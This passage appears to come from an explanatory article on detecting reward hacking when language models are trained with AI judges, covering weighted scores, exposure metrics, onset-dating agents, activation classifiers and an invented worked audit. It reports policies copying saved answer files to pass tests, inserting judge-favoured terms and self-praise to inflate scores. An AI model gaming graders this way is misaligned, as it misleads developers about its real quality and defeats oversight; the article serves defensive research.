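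Approval from a second judge did not rule out an exploited reward. The small reasoning judges had learnt to imitate the reference judge's reasoning, and may have picked up its weaknesses too. When the researchers trained similar judges without that imitation, policies trained with those judges no longer scored well with the reference judge. But the same kinds of trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

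### The written score may not be the reward

A rationale can also mislead an auditor who takes the score at the end of it for the reward. The small judges that scored single answers wrote a whole number from 0 to 9, but Liu and colleagues gave the policy a weighted average of all ten possible scores:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to writing the score $x$. Suppose a judge writes "7" for two answers. For the first, it assigned probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to scores of 6, 7 and 8, so the reward is 6.9. For the second, it assigned 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 8, so the reward is 7.4.

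Training can greatly enlarge this difference. The researchers' version of GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers earn 6.9 and the other four earn 7.4, the average is 7.15 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The higher-scoring answers therefore get +1 and the others get −1, just as they would if the rewards had been 1 and 9. With the written scores, all eight answers would have earned 7 and the policy would have learnt nothing from this prompt.

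The weighted average is useful because it lets training respond to small improvements in quality, but it also lets training respond to small biases. A policy could learn a phrase that makes an 8 slightly more likely without changing the judge's written score of 7 or its stated reasons. An auditor should therefore store the weighted score with each rationale and use it to measure the effect of edits.

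### Finding suspects when the rationales are silent

Some exploits would not show up even in an honest judge's rationale. In early tests of the systems that Wahi describes, agents found saved files containing the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases in a contract analysis test, while the same system passed 68.1% without access to the files. A judge that compared a copied answer with the expected one could truthfully write that they matched.

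A mistake in the test exposed the cheating agents. One case expected agents to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No agent doing the analysis honestly would flag it, but the cheating agents passed the case. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

The same report describes an exploit of a judge that graded explanations. An optimiser found terms that the judge favoured and put them into a standard opening for every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but a separate measure of the agent's precision showed that it was no better at identifying defects. Wahi doesn't report what the judge wrote about these explanations.

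Developers can also test a list of possible exploits before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that check maths answers against a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers took 14 patterns of this kind and measured how often each judge accepted them and how often the policy produced them before training. They combined the two into a measure called exposure:

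$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, 256 in this study. A pattern that makes up 2% of the policy's answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time will earn about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that makes up only 0.5% of the answers, will earn about 1.2. The first pattern is therefore the more urgent problem, even though the judge is easier to fool with the second.

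The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and each time it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only 6 of the 12. The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where a junk answer that the judge accepted was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. An auditor with limited time should therefore sample answers to hard prompts first.

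Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns through an earlier round of training, because they appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy. The method also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later. The method can rank only the exploits that someone has thought of, and few developers would have listed a refusal that cites an invented policy.

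### Comparing answers from different stages of training

An auditor without a list can look at how the policy's answers change. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by building known flaws into training. One judge scored answers against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a warm closing phrase, a fixed three-part format, or self-praise.

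The policy learnt to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and in some of them this did real damage. After training with the self-praise bonus on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the policy scored 36.1 on that benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without any bonus. The researchers recorded the two judges separately, so they could date the start of the hacking to the step at which the bonus and the feature both passed set frequency thresholds.

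They then gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics from each run, and asked it to find that step. The agent could sample answers from any point in training, count phrases and run its own code. It saw no rationales and couldn't see how much of a score came from the bonus. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 fixed steps. Each missed the hacking in three runs.

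In one successful case, the agent noticed that answers to medical questions increasingly ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It measured how common the phrase was at several steps, searched the range where it rose, and dated the start to step 91, which was exactly right. In another, it traced the spread of words related to "empower" to step 115, one step before the reference date. In a third, it dated the start of self-praise to step 480, two steps after the reference date.

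During development, an earlier version built on a different model compared little more than the first and last steps of the "empower" run. It correctly reported hacking because the last answers were full of the exploit, but it dated the start to step 631 instead of 116. A person who reads only the latest high-scoring answers would make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues advise human auditors to choose a suspicious feature, measure how common it is at widely spaced steps, and then read closely around the point where it starts to become more common.

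Finding when an exploit began is easier than identifying what it is. In the self-praise run on medical questions, one version of the agent was only one step off on the start but mistook the exploit for a formatting template. In the run that rewarded warm closing phrases, the same version blamed wordiness. An engineer who acted on those descriptions would have corrected the wrong bias, so the agent's guess still needs to be checked with an edit test.

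The policies also exploited features sooner when those features weren't typical of poor answers. Warm closing phrases were about equally common in good and bad medical answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more typical of bad answers, and that exploit took until step 460. Six runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that the first exploits to spread will often be ones that a judge can praise without sounding odd.

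These exploits were simple, and each run had only one. All of them left words or layouts that a program can count, whereas a subtle distortion of the facts would not. The researchers also didn't test whether the agent would have done better with the judge's rationales, so their results show only that an auditor can sometimes manage without them.

### Reading the reward model's activations

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains one model to get high scores from a fixed scalar reward model by any means. It also trains a small classifier to recognise the resulting exploits from the reward model's activations just before its score. The two train against each other, so the classifier keeps getting new exploits to learn from.

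The researchers tested the classifier on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards:

| Source of evidence | Mean score, genuine answers | Mean score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| The reward itself | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| The classifier, reading activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward barely distinguished the two groups, but the activations did. GPT-4 could also detect much of the difference from the text. Since GPT-4 is now a very old model, a current one might detect much of what it missed.

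The classifier's score can directly reduce the reward for a suspect answer. In the experiments on flattery and length, the researchers multiplied the reward by the square of this score, so an answer that scores 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one that scores 0.21 keeps 4%. This method has an advantage over reading rationales because no one has to name the exploit first.

To fix the grader, though, engineers need to know what the flagged answers have in common, which they can't learn from a probability. False alarms make this harder to work out. The classifier misjudged between 4% and 9% of each group, depending on the task. Suppose that it misjudges 7% of both groups and that 100 of 10,000 answers are exploits. It will flag 93 exploits and 693 genuine answers, so a reader who opens a flagged answer will usually find nothing wrong. Training on one exploit also only partly prepared a classifier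 to detect others. A classifier trained on flattery was fairly good at detecting padding, and vice versa, but transfer between either of these and code written to game its tests was much weaker.

The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which a developer has but an outside customer usually lacks. The researchers built it for reward models that write no text, but a similar classifier might work on a generative judge.

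### Does a rationale help the person reading it?

There is a good case that reading the judge's rationales helps to find an exploited reward. The policy that invented requirements for the screenshot script surrounded them with pages of repeated text and false endings. GPT-4.1's judgment reduced this to a short list of requirements, which is much easier to check against the user's request than the full output. A rationale can show a reader where to look even when its conclusion is wrong, as with the one that praised hidden errors.

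Rationales can also make an auditor less suspicious. For example, gpt-oss-120b wrote that the refused essay contained nothing adversarial, which could falsely reassure an auditor checking for adversarial content. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, warns that their outputs often look coherent and plausible even when they are wrong. It adds that the studies it reviewed on judges' explanations had not tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some had measured coherence or stability, and others had not evaluated the explanations at all.

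An experiment could settle much of this by planting known exploits in some answers, then having reviewers check the same answers with and without rationales. It would have to count both the exploits reviewers found and the good answers they wrongly flagged, because a rationale full of complaints could increase both. None of the training studies described here included such a test. Until there is better evidence, reviewers could read the request and the answer and write down any concerns before opening the rationale. The rationale could still help them find problems they missed, but its conclusion wouldn't influence their first reading.

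### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company trains a chat model with a judge that gives reasons and then a score from 0 to 10. The mean score has risen from 6.2 to 8.4, but users like the answers no better than before. An auditor compares early and late answers and finds four features that have become much more common. She takes 400 late answers that contain all four and counts how many of the judge's rationales mention each feature. Then she removes one feature at a time and has the judge score the answers again.

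| Feature | Early answers with it | Late answers with it | Rationales that mention it | Mean score before removal | Mean score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 35% | 92% | 61% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Headings | 50% | 95% | 44% | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Paragraph praising the answer | 0% | 90% | 3% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Closing offer of more help | 30% | 93% | 2% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Someone reading only the rationales would investigate the worked examples and headings first. Headings have almost no effect on the score, even though nearly half of the rationales include praise for them. Worked examples raise the score by 1.2 points, and the rationales usually list them as a strength. People can then decide whether the examples deserve those points.

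The self-praising paragraph raises the score by 2.3 points, the largest effect in the table. It contains nothing about the user's question, so it should earn no points. Nobody noticed that the judge was rewarding it because only 12 of the 400 rationales mention it. The rationales mention the closing offer about as rarely, but it has no effect on the score, so she can ignore it.

Someone reading a small sample of rationales would probably have missed this. If 3% of rationales mention it, the chance of seeing at least one mention in 20 is 46%. Reaching a 95% chance takes 99 rationales, and even then the reader would have to recognise that one or two passing remarks matter more than dozens about examples and headings.

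The auditor checks whether noise or the presence of an extra paragraph could explain the drop. Scoring the unedited answers again changes the mean by less than 0.1, so the drop isn't noise. She then replaces each self-praising paragraph with a neutral one of the same length, and the mean is 6.4. An extra paragraph of any kind therefore accounts for 0.3 of the 2.3 points, and the self-praise accounts for the other 2.0.

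The 12 rationales that mention the paragraph are still useful. Several of them repeat its statement that the answer meets every requirement, which suggests that the judge treats the policy's opinion of its own work as evidence. The company adds an instruction to ignore such statements. Nobody finds a mention of the paragraph in the next 400 rationales, but removing the paragraph still lowers the mean score from 8.3 to 6.2, so the instruction had almost no effect on what the judge rewarded.

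The company then has a program delete these paragraphs before the judge sees the answers. The policy no longer gains anything by writing them, but it could find a wording that the program misses, so the auditor repeats the removal test as training continues.
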